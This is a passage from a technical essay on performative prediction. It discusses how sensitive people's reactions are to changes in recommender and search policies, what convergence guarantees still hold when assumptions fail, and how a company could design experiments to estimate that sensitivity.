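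Short experiments also miss part of the response. A seven-week experiment captures 52% of people's long-run response if they close a tenth of the remaining distance to it each week, but only 7% if they close a hundredth.

The response also depends on which policies are compared, so a null result for one pair of feeds is weak evidence about another pair, even on the same platform. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on hostility between the parties when they switched X's whole feed algorithm on or off. They also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who did influence this hostility when they used a browser extension to move posts with anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down in X's algorithmic feed.

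### Converting the effects into the theorem's units

Turning the 19 points from the search experiment into a sensitivity requires knowing how far apart the two rankings are in the model's parameters. Suppose a search engine gives each result a score and sorts by it. If the top two scores are 1 apart, the first result loses 19 points when the scores change by 1, a ratio of 0.19. If they are 0.01 apart, a change of just over 0.01 is enough, and the ratio is nearly 19. One experiment is consistent with either value. The gaps between scores vary across searches, so a small change in the model would swap the top two results in only some of them, just as a small change in Wisconsin's scores would relabel only some students.

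The measured sensitivity also depends on what the platform records. If it trains only on clicks, a shift in users' political opinions that left their clicking unchanged would not count towards the sensitivity. Retraining could then converge quickly while those opinions kept changing.

The search experiment doesn't measure sensitivity to a change of policy at all. Its random choice of arrangement is an action within an ordinary MDP, whereas this sensitivity depends on whether people with the same recorded history would react differently to the same page after the engine changed its policy. The X experiment comes closer to measuring it. If the platform's record of a user's state includes the accounts she follows, following a new one is an ordinary transition. But if her views have also changed in ways the record misses, she may react differently to the same post, which would mean the transition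 probabilities have changed.

Even a small change of that kind would violate a condition of one of the available theorems, by Mandal and Radanović. With $\gamma=0.9$, the entries of an occupancy measure add up to 10, so no two occupancy measures are more than about 14 apart. If changing the policy shifts one transition probability by one percentage point, then $\varepsilon_p$ is at least about 0.0007, however different the two policies are. For an environment with ten states and four actions, the theorem requires $\varepsilon_p$ to be below 0.00009. None of the field studies measured such a probability directly, but people would have to respond very little to a change of policy to meet this condition.

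### Guarantees that survive

If people's reactions violate an assumption, weaker guarantees may still hold. The table shows what remains when one assumption fails and the others hold.

| Assumption that fails | Predictive models | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| The reaction is small | A stable model exists if the parameters have a bounded range, but it may be hard to find. Stable mixtures are easier to find. | A stable policy exists, but retraining may not reach it. Locally stable mixtures are available. |
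| The reaction is continuous | Low-regret learning still gives a stable mixture. | Mixtures can be locally stable. If transitions stay within a narrow range, they can also be globally stable up to a remaining gap. |
| The environment has no memory | Retraining converges if the past fades fast enough. Otherwise, low-regret learning still gives a stable sequence. | Retraining converges if the past fades and the penalty is strong enough. |

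Mandal's guarantees for mixtures of policies assume that the environment depends only on the policy drawn for the current episode, so they don't cover users who keep following accounts that an earlier feed suggested.

The guarantees for mixtures also assume that people respond to the model drawn and not to the odds of drawing it. In Wisconsin, this assumption could fail because school counsellors see the labels of many students and may notice that similar students get different ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that officials may ignore predictions that embed preferences they don't share. Counsellors might likewise stop relying on a label that seemed to depend on chance, and their response would then depend on the odds.

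### Designing an experiment to estimate sensitivity

A company could avoid much of the trouble with units by measuring directly whether retraining brings models closer together. It would deploy two models in two similar populations, retrain on the data from each, and divide the distance between the new models by the distance between the old ones. On the rent website, where rents average $1+0.5\,\theta$, publishing 0 in one city and 1 in another would lead to new estimates of 1 and 1.5, so the ratio is 0.5. The company wouldn't have to know $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$. The result is still a lower bound on the worst ratio over all pairs, but the ratio has to stay below some number less than 1 only for the models that retraining can reach, so if retraining never leaves a certain range, the company can restrict its tests to that range.

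It should test several pairs of models, including some that are close together, because the response may change sharply between similar models. But halving the distance between two models doubles the statistical error in the ratio, so keeping the same precision takes four times as many users.

The populations should be whole communities where possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the effect of an action gives a valid lower bound on performative power only if the users in the experiment don't influence one another. Comparing cities or school districts would avoid much of this influence, but a company has fewer of them than individual users, and they differ from one another in more ways.

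To measure memory, the company has to return some populations to their old policy and keep observing them. For policies, it has to present the same choices to people in the same recorded state under each policy, to distinguish changes in people's reactions from changes in their feeds. It must also record what happened between the prediction and the outcome. In Wisconsin, nobody can tell whether the labels had little effect because the help didn't work or because students never received it.

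Large changes are the hardest to test because users notice them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues report that an experiment on Bing from the Google case had to stop after a week because it made the results so much worse. They kept their own changes small enough that early participants gave no sign of noticing them, so they learned nothing about how people would react to a much worse search engine.
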